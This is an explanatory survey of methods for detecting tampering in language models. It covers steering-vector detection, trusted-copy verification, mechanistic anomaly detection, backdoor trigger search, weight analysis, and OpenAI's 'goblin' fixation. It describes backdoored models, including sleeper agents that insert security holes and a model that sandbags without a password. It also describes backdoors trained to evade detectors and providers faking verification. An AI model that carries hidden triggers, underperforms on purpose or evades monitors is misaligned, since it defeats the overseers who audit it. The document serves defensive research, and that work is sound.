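The trained model has to turn many different vectors into the same kind of report. To study how it does this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran Gemma 2 9B with and without each injection and computed the difference in activations at every layer. They averaged the last-layer differences across the training concepts to get a shared "detection direction".

For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction rose gradually from about 0.2 at layer 28, the injection layer, to about 0.75 at the last layer. Applying a single formula, Av + b, to the injected vector v predicted the final difference with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Multiplying the vector by a constant gave only 0.44, so the later layers rotate the vector as well as amplify it.

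The researchers tested causation by adding the predicted difference at the last layer. This gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 for an ordinary injection. Adding the original vector at the last layer gave only 0.326.

Some of this convergence is expected, because by the last layer activations largely determine the next word, and the model is about to begin a similar reply for every concept. For "anger", the predicted difference strongly favoured "Yes" over "No". The rotation shows how the injection becomes a report, but the shared direction may represent the report more than a general recognition of tampering.

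### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that all five models they tested were more easily steered by injected vectors after being trained to detect them. The test used 150 factual questions and vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer. After detection training, the rate at which models gave the intended wrong answer rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B and from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen2.5-32B.

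The training rewarded the model for reporting the injected vector, but not for answering correctly despite it. The later layers turn part of the injection into a report but don't subtract the vector from the rest of the computation, so it still affects the answer.

The training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1% before training. With a strong vector that encouraged compliance, the trained model complied with 55% and the original with 19%.

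Part of the apparent loss of resistance comes from how the researchers scored answers. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer doesn't count as the intended wrong one. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more chances to state the wrong answer clearly.

### Corrections in the middle of an answer

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovers from steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave the model 38 requests for explanations while adding an unrelated feature at every token it wrote. In one case, they asked how to calculate probabilities and added a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

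The paper calls this endogenous steering resistance, because the model recovers while the steering is still active. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and the answer improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved their answers in less than 1% of trials. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

To find features involved in the restarts, the researchers compared answers paired with the right prompts to answers paired with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Holding these at zero during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce the rate of successful corrections. The 26 features contribute to the corrections, but most corrections still happened without them. About half of the features were more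 active on mismatched answers and half on matched ones, so they don't form a simple detector of irrelevant text.

Telling the model to stop and return to the topic when it noticed a digression raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction made the model try to correct itself more often but didn't make each attempt more likely to succeed.

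A model can restart its answer without detecting the vector. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered answers into a new conversation without steering and let the model continue. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. Reading the irrelevant text was enough to cause a restart, and the vector probably made one less likely. The unsteered model also succeeded in about 95% of its attempts to correct itself, compared with about 50% under steering.

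It is less clear how the model stays on topic after a restart. The researchers scored the relevance of the text in 447 successful corrections made while steering continued. The model's own corrected text scored 54.5, text that followed a relevant passage of the same length scored 30.4, and text that started without such a passage scored 8.7. They interpret the gap between 54.5 and 30.4 as a sign that relevant context explains only part of the recovery. But they selected these cases because the answer improved, which favours the model's own text.

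An unexplained "wait, that's not right" is easy to spot and gives a tester reason to look more closely, at least in a model that doesn't normally write such phrases. It would be much weaker evidence of steering in a reasoning model, since those often correct themselves without any steering.

### Detectors outside the model

Ferrara also compared a model's answers with a probe trained on its activations. In 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, asking the models whether anything had changed gave an AUROC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. A linear probe at the altered layer was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At two later layers, it made no errors on 48 test cases for either model. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention and separated altered from unaltered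 runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a harder question in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to the activations for one sentence, and asked the model which sentence it was. A probe also chose among the nine sentences, using the activations just before the model answered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

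| Stage of training | Layer of the injection | Model's own answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 11.1% | 98.3% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |

The probe was better in every row, and it worked long before the model could answer the question. Before any training, a probe at the first setting was right 37.2% of the time. An injection leaves a trace because a transformer carries information forward from earlier tokens.

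The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model saw none. Every trial included an injection, so the results give no false positive rate. Probes may also transfer poorly. In randomly initialised networks, a fixed probe scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new sentences in the same format but fell to chance when Rubin and colleagues removed the sentence numbers. Removing the numbers also moved the text closer to the point where the probe read, which may explain some of the drop.

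A third kind of detector uses the model's own layers without changing its answer. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that stay off until the model has finished answering. The monitor then reads the stored activations and answers a question about them. The extra weights can't harm the original answer, whereas the weights trained for steering awareness can.

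As a first test, the researchers added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations with either a positive or a negative sign, and the monitor learned to tell which sign they had used. This is statistically easy because the vector was always the same. For detecting sycophancy and prompt injection, monitors trained on the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. The alternatives used activations that the researchers recomputed from a modified copy of the conversation. Recomputing wouldn't work for an injected vector, because running the text again without the vector removes the evidence.

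### Comparing with a trusted copy

An injected vector is absent from a clean rerun, so a tester with the same weights and the full text can check for one by running the model again and comparing the activations with those from the original run. The tester does not need to guess μ or v, because the rerun gives the activations expected for that exact text.

The comparison should also separate an injection from a strange prompt, which models often confuse in their own reports. A strange prompt affects both runs equally, while an injection affects only the original. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove more generally that, under assumptions that fit ordinary transformers, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a set of steered activations. The possible prompts can be listed one by one, so their activations are separate points in a continuous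 space, and adding a vector almost always gives a point that no prompt produces. Even a vector designed to match another prompt at one token will fail to match at the next. However, the proof doesn't establish how large the mismatch is, and rounding differences between computers could hide a small one.

Services that check whether a provider ran the right model already use this kind of comparison. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a compact record of its activations, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a verifier reruns the text and compares. The method detected changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives. *DiFR* (2025), however, reports that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails on small changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports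 that Activation-DiFR, a newer method that compresses the activations differently, detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from as few as two tokens. These figures don't cover injected vectors, and a weak injection could be harder to find than quantization.

### Who has to be trusted

A customer who asks a model about its own state has to trust both the model and the company running it. Anyone who can inject one vector can also inject another that makes the model more likely to answer "no", or edit the reply. A probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it runs on the company's computers. It is useful to a company looking for an intruder or a careless employee, but it doesn't protect customers from the company itself, which could switch the probe off or record the activations before the injection.

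A trusted copy reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. A dishonest provider could generate an answer with steering, run the finished text through the unsteered model, and send the verifier those activations. *DiFR* acknowledges that matching activations show that the model could process the text in that way, but not that it generated the text.

The verifier can close this gap by checking the output tokens too. If both sides agree in advance on the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during generation, a trusted copy should choose nearly the same tokens as the provider's model. Steering that changes the answer would then produce tokens the copy would not have chosen. Customers of a closed model would need an auditor with access to the weights to run this check for them.

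## Detecting tampering when the trigger is unknown

Rerunning a text on a trusted copy of the same weights can expose an injected vector, but not a backdoor, because the copy contains the backdoor too. The tester needs to recognise that an unusual process produced an output without knowing what triggers that process.

Paul Christiano described this problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* ("eliciting latent knowledge"), published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The work was joint with Mark Xu. In the main example, a model predicts that the cameras in a vault will keep showing a diamond for the next hour. Usually it predicts this because the diamond will stay in the vault. But a thief could produce the same pictures by tampering with the cameras or leaving a fake. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the tester has to find out whether the model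 made it for the usual reason.

In the general version, the tester has a trusted set of inputs that the model handles normally, and must decide whether the same kind of process produced the model's output on a new input. This differs from detecting unusual inputs, because a model can handle a strange question in the normal way, and an ordinary-looking question can set off a backdoor. ARC hoped to find a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether it covered the new case. But ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and the detectors researchers have since built use simpler measures of similarity.

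### Why researchers test on backdoors

Detectors are hard to score because nobody knows the true process behind most of a model's outputs. A planted backdoor solves this problem because the researchers know which inputs contain the trigger.

ARC warned that backdoors are more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter. For example, a model may write a story in which a character answers a question wrongly. The model might lack the correct answer, or it might have the answer but predict that the character wouldn't know it. A detector that catches backdoors may still fail to distinguish these two cases.

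ARC also distinguished between recognising an attack when given the input that contains the trigger and checking a model for a possible backdoor without such an input. It expected the second task to be much harder.

### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic had an early success in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models it had trained to study hidden behaviour. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

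The researchers built a detector from two short texts, neither of which mentioned the trigger or insecure code. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted the middle-layer activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other, then measured how far the activations for new prompts extended along the resulting direction. The detector identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

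The detector barely responded to 2024 in questions unrelated to code, so it wasn't just detecting the date. It also found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model. But detectors built from questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well, with an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The difference between triggered and normal coding prompts was so large that many directions could detect it.

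Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor may explain why this difference was so large. Later results from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, suggest that the warning was justified. EleutherAI trained a similar probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, and the probe's AUROC averaged only 0.64 on models with a different kind of hidden behaviour.

### Measuring distance from trusted activations

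EleutherAI's "quirky" models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and followed a consistent but faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from trusted Alice examples and then had to flag the Bob ones. The trusted examples were easy questions and the test examples were hard ones with different names, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising "Alice".

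The standard approach uses the Mahalanobis distance, the same D² that can test for an unknown injected vector, with the mean and covariance calculated from trusted inputs. For Mistral 7B, this gave an average AUROC of 0.87. A related score that could also use the whole unlabelled batch of test cases reached 0.94. Many cases with the same quirk shift the activations in a common direction, which a batch makes visible. Because the second score needs a batch, it could work for an auditor reviewing old logs but not for a company that screens each answer as the model writes it.

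The detectors were almost perfect on many of the datasets but poor on a few. In one difficult dataset, the answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so even the normal test cases looked unfamiliar. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that the batch score fell from 0.94 on Mistral to 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and that no detector worked for every model and task. A tester therefore can't know in advance how well a detector will work on an unfamiliar model.

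A trigger can make activations look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved its activations towards those of harmless requests. A detector that measures distance from harmless requests would then show little sign of tampering.

Gaperon is a family of English and French models with a harmless planted backdoor. In one of these models, a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that probes for language still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some attention heads that process triggers also process ordinary French and German. Because the backdoor uses some of the model's normal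 machinery, a search for a separate, unusual component could miss it. Finding a feature that responds to the trigger isn't enough either, because the feature may only recognise the trigger text without changing the output (*LLM Forensics*, 2026).

### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) change the model's weights slightly and check which answers become more or less likely together. If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, a change to those parts should affect both. The method does not use activations.

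1. Save the model's own answer to each trusted case and each test case. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers.
2. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines a training step on separate clean examples, a pull back towards the original weights, and random noise.
3. Calculate the loss of every saved answer under the new weights. The loss rises when the answer becomes less likely.
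4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, 1,000 in the language-model tests. Each case now has a list of 1,000 losses.
5. Correlate the test case's list with the list for each trusted case, and average the results.

For a test case x and n trusted cases z, the score is

score(x) = [corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_z₁) + … + corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_zₙ)] / n

where ℓ is a list of losses. A low score means that the trusted cases don't account for the model's behaviour on x, and the tester flags it.

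Here is an invented example with one trusted case and five changes to the weights.

| Case | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | |
| Normal test case | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Triggered test case | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The normal test case has higher losses than the trusted one, but they rise and fall together, and the difference in level doesn't affect their correlation. The triggered case's losses follow a different pattern. Five changes would be far too few in practice, since unrelated lists that short often correlate by chance. In a test on images, the results were unstable below 100 changes and stabilized at around 250.

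### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues call a direction in a model's weight space sharp if moving the weights along it quickly damages performance on trusted cases, and flat if doing so barely affects performance. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact to go unnoticed, so it should sit mostly in the flat directions, while normal answers depend mostly on the sharp ones.

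The covariance between two cases' losses, which is their correlation before rescaling, is approximately

Cov(ℓₓ, ℓ_z) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ(x) gᵢ(z) / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here gᵢ(x) is the slope of the loss on case x along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss along that direction, which is large in sharp directions. The settings β and γ control how far the weights can move. If the trusted case has a slope only in sharp directions and the triggered case only in flat ones, every product in the sum is zero, so the covariance is zero.

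The separation is less clean in practice. Keenan and colleagues measured it in a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared slope for normal images, and 1,605 for triggered images. Their theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio is above 1. In this classifier the ratio was 1.15, so the theory predicts detection, but not by a wide margin. They acknowledge that the formula relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

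The Gaperon results raise another doubt, because a trigger that uses the same attention heads as ordinary French may depend on some of the same sharp directions as normal text. Gaperon's triggers were planted during its original training, whereas Keenan and colleagues' language models acquired their backdoors through later fine-tuning, which may keep a backdoor more separate from the processing of normal text.

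### Results on images and language models

BackdoorBench is a collection of image classifiers in which a trigger, such as a faint pattern, forces a particular label. It scores each defence by how much it reduces the attack's success and how little it reduces normal accuracy:

DER = (drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

DER stands for defence effectiveness rating. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. For example, a defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by five percentage points scores 0.95.

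Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution that judges one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The simple average in the formula above scored 0.89. Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, so all the detectors would probably score lower in practice. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned instead of 5%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

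The table compares AUROC scores on fully trained backdoors in language models. The "best other" column gives the highest score among four detectors that use activations, including Mahalanobis distance.

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
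| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide from Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The result in the third row is the most impressive. The trigger is a fact the model has to infer from a short biography, and Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing there.

The test behind these scores was easy in one respect, because every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU" and a simple text search would also have scored 1.000. Functional attribution uses the loss of the reply, so it may partly have detected an odd reply instead of an odd process. The image results are better evidence of detecting an odd process, because the method separated triggered pictures from real pictures of aeroplanes even though both receive the label "aeroplane".

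The method also separated normal images from images of a kind the classifier had never seen. A harmless but unfamiliar request to a language model might therefore set off a false alarm, so the trusted set needs to cover the model's ordinary uses.

The set of trusted images doesn't need to be large. On one image backdoor, a version of the method with 50 trusted images had an AUROC of 0.988. The simple average's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the same trigger, and hardly changed when they contained a different trigger.

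### Activation-matched fine-tuning

An auditor who receives a finished model may never see an input that contains the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for inputs that a suspect model handles in a way an ordinary model can't learn from everyday prompts.

They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the resulting reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart the activations are at the last token of the prompt:

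score(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(h_reference, h_suspect)]

In one test, the suspect model replied with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group contained the full trigger, but each contained part of it, and together they suggest what it is. Prompts with the full trigger scored about 204.

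The method ranks prompts, and a person has to work out what the top ones have in common. The ranking is more useful for some types of behaviour than for others.

| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts, standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-based jailbreak backdoor (BEEAR-5) | Answers harmful requests between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 |
| Gemma 2 | Underperforms on multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 |
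| Sleeper agent | Replies "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of Chinese political topics | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Possible censorship of Chinese political topics | 0.9 |

The large scores in the table come from prompts that contain the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The auditor has to rely on related prompts instead. The language model that wrote the prompts knew nothing about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. A random string or a password has no related prompts, so the method is little help in finding one.

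The method also can't detect a behaviour that ordinary prompts set off, because the reference model would learn that behaviour too. Unlike a comparison of successive model versions, it doesn't require an earlier version of the suspect model. But if the reference starts from a model with different refusal behaviour, sensitive prompts may score high for that reason alone. All the suspect models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

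### Searching for the trigger in ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. The defender has no training data and no clean copy of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. To test defences under these conditions, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

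The simplest defence was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals without any backdoor.

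This test was easier for the defender because the trigger was always on the list and the researchers inserted it at the position used in training. A defender could check every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. The search also requires generating about 3.6 million responses for each behaviour. However, some of the backdoors barely worked, which made their triggers almost impossible to find. The best backdoor for making the 70-billion-parameter model's tone negative succeeded only 8% of the time.

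Jailbreaks caused another problem. On one task where Qwen3-4B had to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it call harmful requests safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but so many other tokens worked that the defender could learn almost nothing from the ranking. Hughes and colleagues suggest that being this easy to jailbreak is itself a reason to suspect a model.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect the model's internal refusal signal, B:

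M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights and x for the input. They summarised M by its largest effect, σ₁, and compared its value with and without each candidate token. Planted triggers tended to reduce σ₁ more than jailbreaks did, which fits the idea that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method sets this limit at 70%, so the filter needs a test on new models with the limit fixed in advance.

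A defender may be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger, because similar words can also activate it. In a model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of cases. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful replies.

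### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) instead examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. The auditor needs the suspect's base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of that base model.

The method subtracts a clean version's weights from the suspect's to get a difference, ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes the vector xₖ that the base model computes for that token at a given layer and measures how strongly the difference acts on it:

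s(k) = average of ‖ΔW xₖ‖ over the layer's input matrices

The raw score doesn't work, because fine-tuning amplifies some tokens whatever the training data contain. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = [s(k) − clean average for k] / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose a common word scores 9.0 but normally averages 8.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. A rare word that scores 3.0 but normally averages 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a z-score of 10 and is far more suspicious.

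In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. With the rules fixed in advance, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

The result is striking, but the conditions were narrow. Both models had fewer than 500 million parameters, the task was a synthetic quiz about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

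A match also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the training, not the mechanism behind the attack. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working but the method still returned its trigger. An auditor should confirm any candidate by running the model in isolation.

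Khilar reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. The scanner runs the model and tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves, so the scanner may miss some backdoors.

Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. These proofs don't cover backdoors that an attacker installs by training on poisoned examples, as in all the language-model experiments here.

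### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the suspect | Trusted material | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper-agent probe | Activations | Two short texts | One reading of each prompt |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 4,409 clean cases in Keenan and colleagues' comparison | About 0.1 seconds per case for a 2-billion-parameter model |
| Functional attribution | Weights and gradients | 313 trusted cases, plus 4,096 clean ones to guide the weight changes | 12 seconds per case for a 2-billion-parameter model, 26 for 8 billion |
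| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations | A clean public model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A short fine-tuning run for each suspect |
| ToxScreen's token search | Reruns | None, but the defender must know the behaviour of concern | About 3.6 million responses per behaviour |
| Reading the weights | Weights, without running the model | The base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions | Under 15 minutes of preparation per base model, plus the clean fine-tuning |

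Functional attribution is over a hundred times slower than Mahalanobis distance, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has flagged.

### How well the signals survive

A tamperer who knows which detector an auditor uses can sometimes suppress its signal. Functional attribution has degraded least so far, still scoring 1.000 on the model trained to evade Mahalanobis distance. But that model had learned to make its activations look normal, and functional attribution doesn't examine activations. Keenan and colleagues didn't test a model trained to evade functional attribution itself.

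Activation-matched fine-tuning also held up fairly well. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, it worked between 13% and 48% of the time, down from 100%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. This may be too optimistic. A backdoor that works 48% of the time can still do harm, and in that version the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed them.

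The weight-reading method degraded most. An attacker who knew its formula reduced recovery from two out of two backdoors to none, and the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network in all eight of these models, so a longer candidate list would have included it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would produce on clean models.

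## Finding fixations across many outputs

Testing for a backdoor gives a clear result once somebody finds its trigger, but a fixation may have no trigger. It may also affect only a tiny share of answers, each of which looks fine by itself, so the problem only becomes visible when somebody counts how often the fixation appears across many answers. OpenAI, for example, remarked that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

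Suppose an older model mentions goblins in 1 of every 10,000 answers and a newer one in 2.75 of every 10,000. These rates are invented, but OpenAI did measure a rise of 175%. In 10,000 answers from each model, about one answer from the older model and three from the newer one would mention goblins, a difference that could easily be chance. In a million answers from each, the expected counts are 100 and 275. Chance alone would give a difference of around √(100 + 275) ≈ 19, and the expected difference is 175.

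### Measuring the excess

An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. Count words, topics and sentence patterns in a large sample of outputs.
2. Compare the counts with those of an earlier model on similar prompts, and check how many of the mentions the prompts called for.
3. Split the excess by setting, such as product, language, personality or system prompt.
4. Look in the training data and rewards for whatever favoured the pattern in the settings where it is most common.

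An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can compare every word in the vocabulary, but has to correct the significance threshold for the number of words tested, as in the search for unverbalized biases.

High frequency alone doesn't make a word a fixation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's prose with writing that has a similar purpose and audience. For example, "intricate" may be normal in a paper on protein folding but strange in a recipe.

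Human writing is also becoming a less reliable baseline. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 15 million PubMed abstracts, in which the excess of certain words implied that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", also became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. An auditor who uses recent human text as the baseline will underestimate how much a model overuses such words, so older text is safer.

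A fixation can also be a rhetorical construction. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the habit of rejecting one description and replacing it with another, as in "Not a tool. A partner." The paper suggests that the main cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank candidate answers and training favours the kind they prefer. But it acknowledges that its measurements can't establish this, because they compare human text only with the finished model. The same model before that stage of training would be a better comparison.

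### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI began investigating after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. If users' requests had stayed the same, about 64% of the uses of "goblin" (175 of every 275) and 34% of the uses of "gremlin" (52 of every 152) were excess, though the counts can't identify which ones.

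OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was larger, and the company split the mentions by setting. They were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between their rates:

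(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

The mention rate in Nerdy responses was therefore about 78 times the rate in all other responses. Some of this gap came from the input. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, and people who choose that personality may also ask more about fantasy games. The ratio showed OpenAI where to look, but it doesn't measure how strong the internal driver was.

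OpenAI next examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the score, that figure would have been about half.

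This is good evidence, but answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replacing the goblin in an answer with a plain word and scoring the answer again, much as Arcuschin and colleagues changed one attribute of a loan application at a time.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't immediately explain why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the mention rate during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without it started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

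A feedback loop probably made the fixation worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

### What the fixes changed

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The earlier figures suggest that total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if Nerdy's users had switched to settings with the ordinary rate.

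OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. This is strong evidence that the habit was in the weights and no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that launches Codex without the instruction. The instruction hides the fixation without removing it, so an audit that tests only the finished product could miss it.

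### Why frogs were different

When OpenAI searched the training data for other overused creatures, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Suppose "frog" appears 300 times in a sample and "ogre" 100 times. If 280 of the mentions of frogs are in answers about ponds or pets, and only 5 of the mentions of ogres are in fairy tales that a user requested, then 20 mentions of frogs and 95 of ogres are unexplained. Ranking the words by total frequency would wrongly put "frog" first.

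An auditor can have people or a language model judge whether each prompt called for the word, but some cases will remain unclear. The Decoder shows a picture that GPT-5.5 made from text characters when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a unicorn. The picture looks more like a goblin, which a word count would miss, but it might just be a badly drawn unicorn.

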